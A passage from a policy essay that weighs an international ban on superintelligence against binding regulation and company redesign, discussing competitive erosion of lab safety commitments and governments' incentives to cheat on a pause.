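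ControlAI makes the simplest argument for prohibition. It expects that neither the companies "nor any government on the planet" could control superintelligence. If so, it hardly matters who builds it, and the builder-first argument fails at its second premise, that the danger depends heavily on the builder. Whether safety commitments erode would then matter little, because a lab with a perfect record would be no safer. ControlAI asserts that nobody could control superintelligence but doesn't show it, so its essay won't persuade someone who thinks that enough care would work.

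Lifland's more cautious version does not depend on control being impossible. He thinks researchers are more than a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, and that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing.

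The plan is to seek a ban first, and to build before a more dangerous rival only if a ban proves unattainable. The drawback is that long negotiations could use up the American lead that building first requires.

### Governments under the same pressure

Defenders of the labs can reply that if competition weakens companies' promises, it should weaken governments' promises too. Bengio gives an example, though he wants a slowdown. In 1946 the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control, but the plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. Anthropic sees an "enormous" incentive to cheat on an AI pause, since whoever continues could take the lead, and training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

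American policy in 2026 partly supports the objection. According to Fudan University's analysis, two days before Anthropic's June report the White House issued an order that favored voluntary partnerships over compulsory approval of new models. Fudan interprets this as an effort to keep the United States ahead. In May, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight technology companies to use their AI on classified networks, where outside oversight is harder. A government that depends on these models and fears falling behind has some of the same motives as a lab. It might weaken a ban, much as labs weakened their policies, by adding exceptions for military research or clauses that free one country from it if another cheats.

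But governments don't have to promise investors a return, and they can bind every lab in their territory, which would end the domestic part of the race. They can also hold back out of self-interest. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two rival firms can restrain themselves because a disaster would permanently end both their profits. Two governments that feared losing control of AI would have a similar reason to hold back.

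Such restraint is fragile if either side can advance in secret, a problem that Gan also raises about a common rule for labs. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty as evidence that countries can verify such agreements, but says that arrangements of this kind took decades to build. (That treaty, signed in 1987, ended in 2019 when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.)

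The pressure on governments is a good reason to lower one's estimate of q, but it does not make companies more reliable. Someone who thinks that states would abandon a ban under competition needs to explain why a lab, with fewer powers and more need for money, would keep its standards. Supporters of a ban, in turn, need to explain what would hold governments to it. Lifland admits that giving governments the power to block models has "many huge problems", but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the risks of their own work. This argument is also comparative, and it too sets no minimum standard for the option it favors.

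### A ban, binding rules or better companies

The erosion of safety commitments on its own shows that the public should not rely on promises a lab can rewrite under competitive pressure. This most directly supports binding regulation, because a law can hold the lab's rivals to the same promises. Anthropic attributed its rewrite to a collective action problem, which also supports regulation.

The case for a ban also requires that no weaker enforceable rule would make building AI safe enough. A lab's broken promises cannot establish this, because it depends on how far safety research has come and how much longer it needs. If Lifland is right that the research needs many more years, a slowdown in the United States alone would not be enough, since he estimates that the American lead over China is much shorter.

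In Gan's model, the common rule leaves a 6 percent chance of catastrophe, or about 4 percent if the risk at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75. Both figures exceed the invented 2 percent limit. But the rule sets the pace that is best for the labs as a group, without counting losses to everyone else, so a rule written for the public would presumably set a slower pace. If that pace were slow enough, the rule would differ little in practice from a ban that governments lift once scientists know how to proceed safely.

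The erosion of safety commitments is a reason to redesign companies only where the pressure comes from inside them, such as from investors or from managers who judge their own models. A better charter would not remove the pressure from a lab's rivals. Company design would still matter under a binding law, because regulators would depend on people inside the labs to tell them what the models can do.
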